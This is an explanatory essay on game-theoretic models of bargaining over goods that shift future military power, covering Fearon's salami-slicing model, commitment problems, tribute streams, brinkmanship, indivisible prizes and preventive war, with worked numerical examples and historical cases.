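# Bargaining over technology that shapes future bargaining power

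## What changes when the thing being bargained over is itself a source of power?

States often bargain over goods that would make the receiver stronger in a war, such as a fortified border, land with mines and factories, or a technology with military uses. A power-shifting good is one that raises its holder's chance of winning a later conflict. It therefore also raises the holder's leverage, which is what a party can extract in bargaining because of what it could gain or inflict if the bargaining failed. A state that gives up such a good to keep the peace will face a stronger opponent at the next negotiation, and that opponent cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. This kind of concession is usually called appeasement. The word has carried blame in everyday speech since the Munich agreement of 1938, but here it means only conceding something of value to a challenger to avoid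 a conflict.

### War as a breakdown of bargaining

This problem belongs to a wider theory that treats war as a breakdown of bargaining. Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that several accepted explanations of war do not address this point. A state's expectation that it would gain more than it lost is not enough to explain why it fought, since its opponent could in principle have offered it the same gain without a fight. An adequate explanation has to identify what prevented such an offer.

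In a simple example, two states, A and B, must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less than that. Every division that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which runs from $30 to $70 for A. Its width, $40, is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. In general, if A would win with probability p, the whole prize counts as 1, and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>.

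If A's chance of victory rises to 80 per cent, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so the range for A's share runs from $60 to $100. The range has moved in A's favour but is as wide as before. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) concludes that, in general, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. A weak state should therefore still get a deal, though a bad one.

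Fearon's result needs three assumptions: there is some true probability that one side would win, the leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the matter in dispute can be divided finely enough. He regards all three as mild, though he allows that Hitler may have liked the gamble. When a prize is indivisible, states can usually add money or link it to another issue, much as the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The result can fail when the states disagree about who would win. If both states in the example felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. Leaders have private information about their armies and their resolve, and they have reason to bluff about it, so they cannot always resolve the disagreement by talking. Fearon accepts this as one of the two main ways rational states can end up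 at war.

### Why a division that both sides prefer may fail to hold

The other way bargaining can fail is through a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides are fully informed. A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing could stop it. Fearon gives the analogy of two gunslingers. Each would rather they both live than have a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. States also have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, a condition scholars of international relations call anarchy.

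The classic case is a shift in strength over time. A state is rising if both sides expect its relative power to grow, and declining if they expect it to shrink. In a two-year version of the example, there is $100 to divide each year, and a war in the first year gives the winner both years' money, still at a cost of $20 to each side. B, the declining state, has an 80 per cent chance of winning that war. If it waits a year, its chance falls to 10 per cent.

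If B fights now, it can expect $140 (80 per cent of $200, less $20), and A can expect $20. Both would do better under an agreement that gave B the whole $100 this year and $60 next year, leaving $40 for A. But next year A could expect $70 from a war, so it will not then settle for $40. B can count on at most $130 without fighting ($100 now and $30 later), so it does better to attack at once. Neither state has mistaken the other's strength or intentions, and A would commit to the agreement if it could. The result depends on the size of the shift in power. If B's chance of winning had fallen only to 70 per cent, it could still have secured $50 in the second year by threatening war, for a total of $150, and would have had no reason to attack.

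In Fearon's account, a declining state such as B may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He applies this to Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where a more aggressive Russian policy would endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have had reason to press its advantage, so Germany could not have relied on the promise. Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon claims only that this logic may have made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

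### Goods that are enjoyed and goods that shift power

In the two-year example, A grows stronger on its own, perhaps through industrial or population growth. With a power-shifting good, the agreement causes the shift, so B weakens itself by signing.

Many goods do nothing of the kind. A state that wins a larger share of a fishery, or the return of a shrine, enjoys what it has won and is hardly better placed to demand more. The difference is one of degree, because a government can turn almost any wealth to military use in the end, and because most power-shifting goods are also worth having for their own sake. Three examples show the double character:

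- A fortified border shelters the people behind it, and it also gives its holder a safer place from which to attack.
- A weapons technology may bring prestige and industrial skill, and it also changes what its holder can threaten.
- A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, could do commercial work for its holder and could also help it to design weapons or break into an opponent's computers; how far this would alter the odds of a war is still conjecture.

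The problem also arises outside military conflict. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) mentions firms that divide a market under the threat of a price war in which the larger firm would fare better, and political parties that negotiate over an electoral system that will then determine their strength in the legislature.

Transfers of power can also help to keep the peace. If a rising state's growth tempts its neighbour to attack, the rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that had gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. The effect of a transfer depends on whether it widens or narrows the shift in power that the parties fear.

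The success function, p(x), gives the probability that a state wins a war when it holds a share x of the good being bargained over. In the simplest version, p(x) = x, so a state with a third of the territory has a one-in-three chance of winning. In Fearon's model, the odds in each period depend on the division in the previous period. A state that seizes land cannot use it until the next period, so a victim that resists immediately fights at the old odds, while one that acquiesces faces the new odds later.

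The second is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payment of $100 due next year counts as $90 today, and the same payment due in two years counts as $81. A state with a high δ cares a lot about what it will lose later by making a concession now.

Fearon compares a good that affects the odds of winning a war with one that does not. Suppose that two states each start with half the territory, and that one makes demands which the other can only accept or fight. Let the discount factor δ be 0.9, and let war cost the second state half of what the whole territory yields in one period. If the odds of winning stay even however the territory is divided, the first state can demand an extra 5 per cent of the territory immediately, but no more after that. If the odds follow the territory, so that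 p(x) = x, it can demand only half of one per cent in the first period, because the second state knows the loss will weaken it and resists harder. But the first state is then slightly stronger and can make another demand. After ten periods it has gained the same 5 per cent, and it can continue to demand more.

### Where the problem was first isolated

For centuries, diplomats held that imbalances of power are dangerous and worried about adding to a rival's strength. In Fearon's view, they lacked a clear explanation of why this worry should lead to war. Bargaining theory implies that the weaker side should simply concede more, as B did when A's chance of victory rose to 80 per cent. Fearon calls this objection paralysing for goods that are only enjoyed, but it loses its force when the concession itself would make the weaker side weaker still.

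He credits the insight to R. Harrison Wagner. In *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1994) set out to settle a dispute over whether equality of power prevents war, inequality prevents it, or the distribution of power makes no difference. He argued that each claim follows from some plausible set of premises. One of the most important premises concerns the terms of a compromise. If they alter the distribution of power between the antagonists, they also alter the probability that anyone will enforce the agreement.

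Fearon's 1995 article discussed the idea briefly under the heading of strategic territory and appeasement. His main illustration was the Winter War of 1939, which followed Finland's refusal to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns doubted that Stalin would stop at the islands. Fearon says that Stalin's inability to commit himself may have led or contributed to the war, and he notes that private information also caused problems in the negotiations. His 1996 manuscript contains the full model, in which two states bargain over territory in each period and each division sets the odds for the next.

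The formal literature on this problem stayed small for some time. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell knew of only two models that focused on it, one by Fearon and a closely related one by Schwarz and Sonin from 2003. Powell treated it as a third kind of commitment problem, alongside preventive war and the advantage of striking first, and argued that large, rapid shifts of power drive all three. The topic has since become part of teaching, and the textbook chapter *Power and Commitment Problems* lists bargaining over objects that influence future bargaining power among its keywords.

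Fearon opened the manuscript with two questions, and intuition is a poor guide to either. The first is whether such bargaining will be peaceful. War seems plausible because no promise of restraint is believable, but a frozen peace seems equally plausible, with each side refusing to yield anything and the other, knowing this, not pressing. The second is where the concessions stop if the states avoid war. They might stop at a division both states can live with, or continue until one state has nothing left.

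## What happens when such a good can be handed over in small steps?

Fearon concludes that the bargaining stays peaceful if the states can divide the good finely and a small transfer only slightly changes each side's odds of winning a war. How far the concessions go depends on how sharply those odds respond to what each state holds. They can stop at a division both states accept, or continue until one state has little or nothing left.

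### The model

Two states share a territory, of which state 1 holds a share x and state 2 holds the rest. In each round, state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Fearon suggests picturing the announcement as a military grab, which state 2 must then tolerate or fight to reverse. If state 2 accepts, each state enjoys its new share for that round and the next round begins. If state 2 fights, the winner takes the whole territory for good.

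State 1's chance of winning a war in round t is p(x<sub>t−1</sub>), which depends on the share it held in the previous round. War also has a one-off cost for each state, c<sub>1</sub> or c<sub>2</sub>, measured relative to what the whole territory yields in one round. Both states know all of this.

Fearon looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means a pair of strategies in which neither state relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came. There is exactly one. State 1 always demands the largest share that state 2 would rather yield than fight over, so state 2 is indifferent between the two. If state 2 values territory in proportion to its size, the demand x<sub>t</sub> solves this equation:

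(1 − p(x<sub>t−1</sub>)) / (1 − δ) − c<sub>2</sub> = (1 − x<sub>t</sub>) + δ [ (1 − p(x<sub>t</sub>)) / (1 − δ) − c<sub>2</sub> ]

The left side is state 2's expected payoff from fighting now, which is its chance of winning times the value of holding everything forever, minus the cost of the war. The right side is its payoff from accepting, which is its remaining share for this round plus the discounted value of fighting next round at worse odds. Even if no war follows, state 2's value next round is the same, because state 1 will again make a demand that leaves state 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting.

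### Fifty slices

With the simplest success function, p(x) = x, and with δ = 0.9 and c<sub>2</sub> = 1, holding the whole territory forever is worth 10. From an even split, state 2 can expect 4 from an immediate war (half of 10, less 1). Suppose state 1 demands 51 per cent. State 2 keeps 0.49 this round, and next round it could expect 3.9 from a war, which is worth 3.51 today. The total is 4, the same as from fighting now, so it accepts. A demand for 52 per cent would leave it with a total of 3.9, so it would fight.

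The same calculation sets the size of every later slice. By accepting, state 2 delays the cost of war by one round, which saves it 0.1, since a cost of 1 next round counts as 0.9 today. But it permanently loses the slice and the military strength that comes with it, a loss worth ten times what the slice yields in one round. The saving equals the loss when the slice is 0.01, or in general c<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>. State 1 therefore takes one per cent of the territory each round, and by this formula state 2 disappears after fifty rounds.

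State 2 could lose everything sooner than that. Once it is down to a tenth of the territory, its expected winnings from a war only just cover the cost of fighting, so it has no reason to refuse a demand for the rest. At some point, such a state prefers to "go out of business", as Fearon puts it, without a fight.

If the good did not affect power, the same saving would have to cover only one round's yield, so state 2 would give up 0.10 at once and nothing afterwards.

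State 1 does better by slicing than by overreaching and causing a war. If its own cost of war is also 1, a war at the start would be worth 4 to each side, while the territory is worth 10 if nobody fights. State 2 gets about 4 in either case, so slicing gives state 1 about 6, which includes the 2 that a war would have destroyed.

The argument requires p(x) to be continuous, so that a thin enough slice changes the odds by as little as desired. Some slice will then always be small enough that handing it over to delay the war is worthwhile. Where the odds jump, for instance at a river line, even the thinnest slice may shift them too much to be worth handing over. The next section covers that case.

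The strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure salami tactics, which means taking a good in slices, each too small to be worth a war. A more patient state 2 loses thinner slices, but it still loses them. At δ = 0.99 the formula gives a slice of 0.0001, and state 2 would last five thousand rounds. The slices shrink this much partly because the model treats the loss of welfare from war as one-off. Powell points out that such a loss becomes negligible beside the total stakes as δ approaches 1, so war is relatively less harmful to a more patient state 2. Fearon also considered a war that lowers welfare permanently. In that case the slices still shrink towards nothing, but more slowly. If the permanent loss is 0.1 per round, the slice is 0.01 at δ = 0.9, as before, but falls only to 0.001 at δ = 0.99.

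### When the concessions stop

In the case just worked through, an extra percentage point of territory always adds one point to the chance of victory. Fearon also considers a family of straight lines, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, cut off at 0 and 1, where the slope b measures how strongly the chance of victory responds to territory. He calls the situation offence-dominant if b is greater than 1, so that small changes in holdings near equality change the chance of victory a lot, and defence-dominant if b is less than 1, so that they change it only a little.

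International relations scholars use these terms loosely, as Fearon acknowledges. His usage excludes the advantage of striking first and any tactical advantage the attacker has over the defender, though others often include both. In the table, δ = 0.9 and c<sub>2</sub> = 1, as before.

| Slope b | First slice from an even split | Where the process leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (defence-dominant) | 1.8 per cent | State 1's share settles at 70 per cent, wherever it began |
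| 1 | 1.0 per cent | State 2 disappears, wherever the process began |
| 1.5 (offence-dominant) | 0.7 per cent | State 2 disappears if state 1 began above 30 per cent; state 1 shrinks to 10 per cent if it began below |

With b = 0.5, state 1 wins a war with probability 0.6 when it holds 70 per cent of the territory. State 2 can then expect 3 from fighting (40 per cent of 10, less 1) and 3 from keeping its 30 per cent for ever, so it has no reason to yield more. State 2 has become harder to coerce as it has shrunk, because its chance of winning has fallen more slowly than its territory. If state 1 started with 90 per cent, it would have to hand land back until it reached 70. In general, state 1's share settles at ½ + c<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ)/(1 − b), which is somewhat above one half because state 1 makes all the demands.

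With b = 1.5 the same formula gives 0.3, but this balance point is unstable. An even split is above it, so state 1 gains. Its first slice is smaller than in the other two cases, but each slice is about 3 per cent larger than the one before, and state 2 is gone within about thirty rounds.

If state 1 starts with just under 30 per cent of the territory, state 2 would rather fight than accept the division, so state 1 has to give it land to avoid war, even though state 1 makes the offers. Each offer strengthens state 2, so the next must be larger. State 1 ends up with a tenth of the territory. State 2 leaves it that much because the losses from conquering the rest would exactly equal its value. Fearon connects this to Paul Kecskemeti's observation, in a study of how wars end, that the losing side often keeps some bargaining power after its forces have been destroyed.

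Under offence dominance, each concession is more dangerous, so state 2's threat to stand firm should be more credible. State 2 does resist harder, and the opening slice is less than half as large as under defence dominance (first column of figures). But state 2 still cannot credibly refuse a thin enough slice, and losing one makes it less able to refuse the next, so offence dominance does not freeze the division.

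### How much depends on the rules of bargaining

If one side makes every demand in a model, that rule alone could easily produce lopsided results. Fearon therefore asked which results still hold under other bargaining rules. He allowed any procedure in which both states can choose to fight in every round, and looked only at outcomes in which no war occurs and territory moves in one direction.

The argument depends on whether a state is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight now than live with the present division for ever. State 1 is dissatisfied if p(x) is greater than x + c<sub>1</sub>(1 − δ), again assuming that it values territory in proportion to its size. Because war is costly, the two states can't both be dissatisfied at the same division. If one of them is dissatisfied, a peaceful path must move in its favour, because otherwise its future would be no better than the present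 division and it would do better to fight now.

Suppose that war costs both states the same. With b = 0.5, state 1 is dissatisfied when it holds less than 30 per cent, and state 2 is dissatisfied when state 1 holds more than 70 per cent. Whatever the bargaining rules, a peaceful path that starts outside the 30 to 70 per cent range must lead into it. With b = 1.5, the larger state is the dissatisfied one. State 1 is dissatisfied when it holds between 70 and 90 per cent, so a peaceful path from there leads to a share between 90 and 100 per cent. Fearon's theorem deals with smooth curves of the same general shape, but the reasoning also applies to these straight lines.

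Under offence dominance, both states could permanently accept a division in the middle zone, between 30 and 70 per cent, but whether they do depends on the bargaining rules. In the model with one-sided demands, an even split moves towards state 2's disappearance. Fearon conjectures, but did not prove, that such a division would hold if both sides had to agree to any change.

In the example of the fifty slices, p(x) = x, so neither state is dissatisfied at any division, and state 2 disappears entirely because state 1 has the right to make the demands. If the two states instead announced their demands simultaneously, and fought whenever these were incompatible, almost any path could be an equilibrium, including one that ended in war, as long as it moved slowly. This case is therefore the weakest evidence that power-shifting goods have dynamics of their own, although it is the easiest to calculate.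 The results for the sloped lines are much better evidence.

The peaceful result also depends on the two states being equally patient. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) studies a two-period version in which the states' discount factors can differ. It finds that war can occur if the odds of winning respond steeply to territory and the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state needs a large concession now to make up for its coming weakness, and the rising state values its future gains too little to grant one. Chadefaux adds that discount factors are hard to observe, so it is difficult to tell which governments the result applies to.

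### What "peaceful" means here

In these models, an outcome is peaceful if nobody fights, and economists would also call it efficient because no resources are wasted on war. An outcome can be both even if one of the states does not survive. In the example with fifty slices, state 2 agrees to every step and peacefully loses everything it had, including its sovereignty.

State 2 consents partly because it discounts future losses. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a loss in the fiftieth round weighs little more than half of one per cent of what the same loss would weigh today. If a round lasts a year, a few decades of peace are therefore enough to compensate state 2 for its eventual extinction. Its people might not agree, particularly those who will be alive in the last rounds.

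The model does not explain why small states sometimes fight great powers they can expect to lose to, as Finland did in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994. Fearon suggests reasons from outside the model: the small state may be building a reputation or hoping that another great power will intervene, or its leaders may face different incentives from its citizens. Any of these would make a state less likely to disappear without a fight than the formula implies.

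Fearon also cautiously predicts that small states will be absorbed and federations consolidated in historical periods when offence dominates, and that secession will be more likely when defence does. If nuclear weapons have put the great powers in a defence-dominant world, as many scholars believe, large states should now be under pressure to break up. He admits that this stretches a two-state model, since a threatened state in a larger system can look for allies.

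### One payment or a stream of payments

Ceded territory stays with the other side, but a country paying tribute can stop. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, compared a single large payment with a continuing stream of payments. In their model, country A would gain from a war and country B would lose, and B can offer transfers to keep A from attacking.

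A single payment will usually fail to prevent an attack. Once A has the money, war is as attractive as before, or more so if the money has made A stronger. A can then attack or ask again. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay. The exception is a payment that removes the motive for the attack. Schwarz and Sonin mention a legend that the citizens of Rome gave Attila all the city's gold, which left him much less to gain by conquering it.

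If B pays in a stream, A forfeits the remaining payments by attacking. A will hold back as long as those payments are worth more to it than a war. B will keep paying as long as it would lose more from a war than from the payments, and as long as it expects an attack if it cuts them. Schwarz and Sonin prove that when both countries value money in proportion to its amount, a stream that keeps the peace always exists, even if the payments shift the balance of power. They cite as examples the annual contributions that medieval cities made to stronger neighbours and the modest but regular tributes that the Mongols collected.

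In one example, a war would bring A a lasting income of 1 if B were paying it nothing, and being paid at a rate c raises that income to 1 + c/(1 + c). The payments rise over time towards about 1.62. At that rate A receives as much as a war would bring, so its demands stop growing. Early on, B can pay less than a war would bring A, because A also gains by waiting until it is stronger.

The countries share the gains from peace very differently from the states in Fearon's model. In Fearon's model, state 1 makes the demands and keeps everything that peace saves, whereas here B sets the rate of payment and leaves A no better off than if A had gone to war at the start. Both models predict peace, so that prediction does not depend on which side sets the terms, but the amount paid for peace does.

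In the second model, what A could win in a war depends on the payments it is receiving immediately beforehand, so its extra strength shrinks if the payments shrink. The model therefore fits money or supplies better than it fits land, or knowledge, which the recipient keeps.

### When each payment hurts more than the last

The result changes if the countries are risk-averse, which here means that an extra unit of income matters more to a country the poorer it is. A growing stream of payments is then awkward, because each increase hurts B more and benefits A less than the last.

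Schwarz and Sonin give an example in which no peaceful equilibrium exists. A war would always raise A's income by 2 above whatever it was receiving, and B would lose that amount plus whatever the war destroyed. To keep A from attacking, B's payments would have to rise at a constant rate forever. The harm to B grows much faster than the payments, and its total over the future is infinite even after discounting. An immediate war would also do B great harm, but a finite amount, so B prefers to fight. Peace breaks down only because risk aversion is combined with the shift in power. If payments had no effect on A's strength, a peaceful stream of payments would exist even for risk-averse countries.

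This seems to contradict Fearon, whose peaceful result also covers risk-averse states. The results differ because Fearon limits what the weaker side can lose. In his model, state 2 can lose only its territory, and even total elimination counts as a finite loss. In Schwarz and Sonin's example, B's payments have no ceiling, and a war would spare it the later increases. The example proves that gradual appeasement can be worse than war when there is no limit to what the other side can extract. But it is an extreme case and gives little idea of how risk-averse a real government would have to be to prefer war.

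The same reasoning may apply inside states. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that Louis XVI and Nicholas II refused to share power because they feared that any concession would strengthen the opposition and lead to further demands. They present no evidence about what either monarch thought, so this is only a possible reading of the two revolutions.

### Threats that come in small steps

So far the aggressor has stood to gain from war, but many states that make threats would lose by carrying them out. If such a state can only choose between all-out war and doing nothing, its threat is not credible, and in this model it can extract no payment.

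The side making threats, A, can do better if it can take an observable action that might lead to war but probably will not. Schwarz and Sonin call this brinkmanship. Suppose B pays A a regular sum, and A takes one of these risks whenever B pays too little. If A ever lets an underpayment pass, B concludes the threats are empty and stops paying for good. A therefore has a reason to run the risk, as long as war is unlikely enough that A prefers the gamble to losing all future payments. B can see this, so it pays. A can extract nearly everything B would save by avoiding war, even though war would harm both sides.

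Their example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who tried to blackmail Louis XV with secret letters about plans to invade Britain. Publishing all the letters would have ruined d'Eon too, and the court did not take him seriously. He then printed a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints. Each disclosure did limited harm but carried some risk that the English would guess where the papers were and try to steal them. France gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

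This result is weaker than the others. The same game also has an equilibrium in which B pays nothing. In other equilibria, A takes its risks on a regular schedule, so war eventually becomes likely. The proof also assumes that payments leave the balance of power unchanged. Schwarz and Sonin therefore solve the problem of a sliced threat separately from that of a power-shifting payment, and do not settle what happens when a state uses brinkmanship to obtain goods that make it stronger.

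### Slices that the other side cannot measure

In all these models the weaker side knows exactly what it is giving up. In practice it may not, because an installation on a disputed island, for example, could be civilian or military. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant that takes some share of a good and a responder that sees only an imperfect signal of how much was taken. The responder can accept the claim or start a costly conflict.

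Conflict then occurs with some probability even though each side knows the other's preferences perfectly. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take so much that accepting no longer made sense. The responder must therefore sometimes fight, and in the equilibrium with the least conflict it does so whenever the signal passes a threshold. The risk of conflict falls as the responder observes the claim more accurately, and disappears if observation is perfect.

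Repetition can help the responder deter greedy claims if both sides see the same sufficiently informative signals. The responder treats the threshold as a tripwire, and risks permanent conflict if it fails to act when the claimant crosses it. But Wolitzky also considers the case in which a rejected claim leads to a conflict that neither side can undo. Each new slice then adds another chance of conflict, which becomes almost certain over a long enough series. In his basic model, claims don't change the parties' strength, so this danger comes from the slicing alone.

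## When do fully informed states fight rather than concede?

In Fearon's model, states stay at peace because a concession can always be made small enough to be worth granting. If no concession is small enough, they may fight even though neither is uncertain about the other. Fearon finds that this can happen when the good can be divided only into large pieces, or when the odds of victory jump at a particular division. War can also break out because a leader enjoys the gamble, but Fearon gives this little weight because most governments care above all about their own survival and territory.

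Private information explains some wars badly, which is one reason to study wars between fully informed states. Powell points to long civil wars, in which each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve after a few years of fighting. Yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. He also argues that Britain and Nazi Germany would eventually have fought even with full information, because Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned what he wanted. He accepts that this is a judgement about something that cannot be observed.

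### Goods that come in lumps

Two states may have no practical way to share a small island. If a government's citizens care only about holding all of a region, the government may gain nothing from part of it. Parties bargaining over an electoral system may have only a few workable options.

This example uses the offence-dominant case from the last section, with a slope of 1.5, δ = 0.9 and war costs of 1 for each state. If state 1 holds 75 per cent of the territory, it has an 87.5 per cent chance of winning a war. War is then worth 7.75 to state 1 (87.5 per cent of 10, less 1), while keeping its present share for ever is worth 7.5. State 1 is therefore dissatisfied, and state 2 must concede something or fight a war worth only 0.25 to it.

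If state 2 can hand over a single percentage point, it will. It keeps 0.24 this round and could expect 0.1 from a war next round, worth 0.09 today, for a total of 0.33. But suppose the smallest possible concession is five points. State 2 would keep 0.20 this round, and its chance of winning would fall to 5 per cent. It could no longer gain by fighting, so state 1 would take the rest in the next round. State 2 does slightly better by fighting at once, even though it would get far more from a permanent division of 80 to 20, which would be worth 8 to state 1 and 2 to state 2.

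Patience makes this problem worse. At δ = 0.99, holding the whole territory forever is worth 100, and an immediate war is worth 11.5 to state 2. If state 2 concedes one point instead, it keeps 0.24 this round and faces a war next round worth 10, or 9.9 when discounted to today. The total of 10.14 is less than 11.5, so state 2 fights over the same one-point concession that it accepted at δ = 0.9. Conceding delays the war by one round but lowers state 2's chance of winning in every later round, and a patient state gives those rounds more weight.

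If state 2 is patient enough, it will fight rather than concede the smallest lump to a dissatisfied state 1, however small that lump is. Fearon notes that this result does not depend on treating the cost of war as a one-off loss. If neither state is dissatisfied and state 2 is this patient, the division does not change, because state 2 will not concede a lump and state 1 would rather keep what it has than fight for more.

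The result also refines the old belief that imbalances of power cause war. When the states are very patient and the good is lumpy, they keep the peace if they are roughly equal, because neither is dissatisfied, or if one is overwhelmingly strong. The risk of war arises when the imbalance is between these extremes. The larger state makes the demand that leads to war under offence dominance, and the smaller one does under defence dominance.

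Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war, because states could always draw lots for a prize they cannot divide. Many scholars treat it as one, on the ground that an indivisible prize allows no compromise. Suppose that the $100 prize from the first example is an island that cannot be shared. War is again worth $30 to each side, while a coin toss for the island is worth $50 to each. But the loser of the toss would have nothing and could still expect $30 from a war, so it would not honour the result. The problem is that the states have no way to bind the loser. Similarly, two companies can save money by arbitration only if the losing company cannot then go to court. The same reasoning covers leaders who enjoy risk, since they too would do better with a lottery that had the same odds as war but none of its costs.

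### The river

The military value of land may change abruptly even if the states can divide it as finely as they like. Fearon imagines two states with their capitals at opposite ends of the territory and a river halfway between them. A state that holds all of its own bank can defend itself well, but an enemy with a foothold there can conquer it quickly. A state therefore has no chance of winning a war if it holds less than half the territory and is certain to win if it holds more than half.

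Suppose the river is the present border and state 1 is better at turning land into military strength, so p(1/2) = 0.7. With δ = 0.9 and war costs of 1, war is worth 6 to state 1 and 2 to state 2. This is equivalent to 0.6 for state 1 and 0.2 for state 2 in every future round.

| Outcome | State 1, per round | State 2, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Present border for ever | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| War | 0.60 | 0.20 |
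| Lasting split of 65 to 35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

State 1 prefers war to the present border, so it will not leave things as they are. Both states would do better than war under any lasting division that gave state 1 between 60 and 80 per cent, such as the 65 to 35 split. But to carry out the split, state 2 must let state 1 across the river. State 1 would then be certain to win a war, so it could demand everything in the next round, and state 2 would have no reason to resist. State 2 would receive 0.35 once and then nothing, while fighting now is worth 2 to it.

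A smaller concession does not help. If state 2 gave up only a thin strip of its bank, it would keep almost 0.5 for one round and then lose everything. State 1 would gain from a binding promise to stop at 65 per cent, but it has no way to make one.

War also depends on patience, and in this example it breaks out only if δ is above 0.8. Below that level, the bargaining is peaceful but state 2 is eliminated. At δ = 0.75, for instance, holding everything forever is worth only 4. War is worth 1.8 to state 1, less than the 2 it gets from keeping half, and only 0.2 to state 2. State 2 would therefore give up 80 per cent, enjoy the remaining 20 per cent for one round, and then disappear.

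Mountain passes, fortified borders and high ground such as the Golan Heights could produce similar jumps. A jump can also come from how leaders think about war. Wagner suggested to Fearon that leaders may not work with finely graded probabilities. They may believe they have a chance with the land they hold but would be crushed if they gave up any more.

### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

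Powell connects the river case to two more familiar causes of war, preventive war, in which a state attacks because its rival is growing stronger, and pre-emption, in which a state attacks because whoever strikes first has the advantage. In all three cases, peace fails if the coming shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save.

Let M<sub>1</sub>(t) and M<sub>2</sub>(t) be what each state could secure for itself by fighting in round t, and let V be the value of holding everything for ever. State 1 expects to grow stronger, so it has to persuade state 2 not to attack now. It can offer state 2 the whole of this round's benefits, which are worth 1. For later rounds, it can credibly offer only what it will not be able to take by force. Its best offer is therefore worth 1 + δ[V − M<sub>1</sub>(t+1)], and if M<sub>2</sub>(t) is greater than that, state 2 attacks. Since 1 + δV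 equals V, the condition for war can also be written this way:

δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>1</sub>(t) > V − [M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t)]

The left side measures how much state 1's ability to take things by force grows if state 2 waits a round. The right side is the surplus, the amount a war now would destroy. In the river example, the surplus is 2 (10 − 6 − 2). Once across the river, state 1 could secure 9 by fighting, which is worth 8.1 today, or 2.1 more than the 6 it could secure now. The shift slightly exceeds the surplus, so the states fight.

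The two-year example also satisfies the inequality. Waiting a year raises what A can secure by war from $20 to $70, and this $50 gain exceeds the $40 that peace would save. The inequality therefore covers both growth that would happen anyway and growth that a concession causes.

Suppose that the states are very patient and that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever they are fighting over. A declining state will start a preventive war if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth, that is 25 percentage points. The same threshold applies to pre-emption, because a state that talks instead of attacking lets its opponent strike first. In the same example, talks will break down if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked.

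In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in the odds can cause war if the states are patient enough and one of them is dissatisfied at the division where the jump occurs. Since rivers and ridges are common, wars over them should be common too, which raises a doubt about the river result. Powell shows that the result depends partly on how the model treats the cost of war and on who makes the offers. If war permanently destroys a share d of the benefits, a tiny jump is still enough when the dissatisfied state makes the offers, because it keeps the whole surplus and leaves its opponent nothing to offset future losses. When the other state makes the offers, the jump must exceed d/(1 − d). A jump that large guarantees war, but a smaller one causes it only under some bargaining rules.

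Even without a shift in power, a fully informed state that could deter its rival indefinitely may choose war because deterrence costs too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two must together spend on arms to keep the peace.

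### Bargaining over power itself

If both states can see that a shift in power will lead to war, they have a reason to bargain over the shift. Chadefaux asks why the rising state does not give up some of its future strength in advance. In the two-year example, B attacked because it expected $140 from war and at most $130 from peace. Suppose A scrapped enough weapons to hold its second-year chance of winning at 80 per cent instead of 90. A could then demand only $60 in the second year, so B could count on $100 in the first year and $40 in the second. B would get the same $140 it expects from war, and A would get $60 instead of the $20 it expects from war. If A disarmed slightly further, B would strictly prefer peace.

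Chadefaux proves a general version of this (Proposition 2). Two states bargain for two rounds, and each offer specifies both a division of territory and a division of capabilities. Capabilities, such as weapons or troop positions, affect the odds of winning but bring no benefit in themselves. The odds in the second round depend only on the capabilities agreed in the first. Every subgame perfect equilibrium of this game is peaceful.

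In the proof, the proposing state can always offer to leave the capabilities as they are and divide the territory according to the present odds of winning a war. The other state then gets at least as much as it could expect from war, and the proposer does better than by fighting, because both avoid the losses of war. The proposer therefore never gains by making an offer the other will reject. Chadefaux concludes that a large, rapid shift in power between two states cannot explain a war by itself. Something must also have stopped them from bargaining over the shift, or made such a bargain too expensive.

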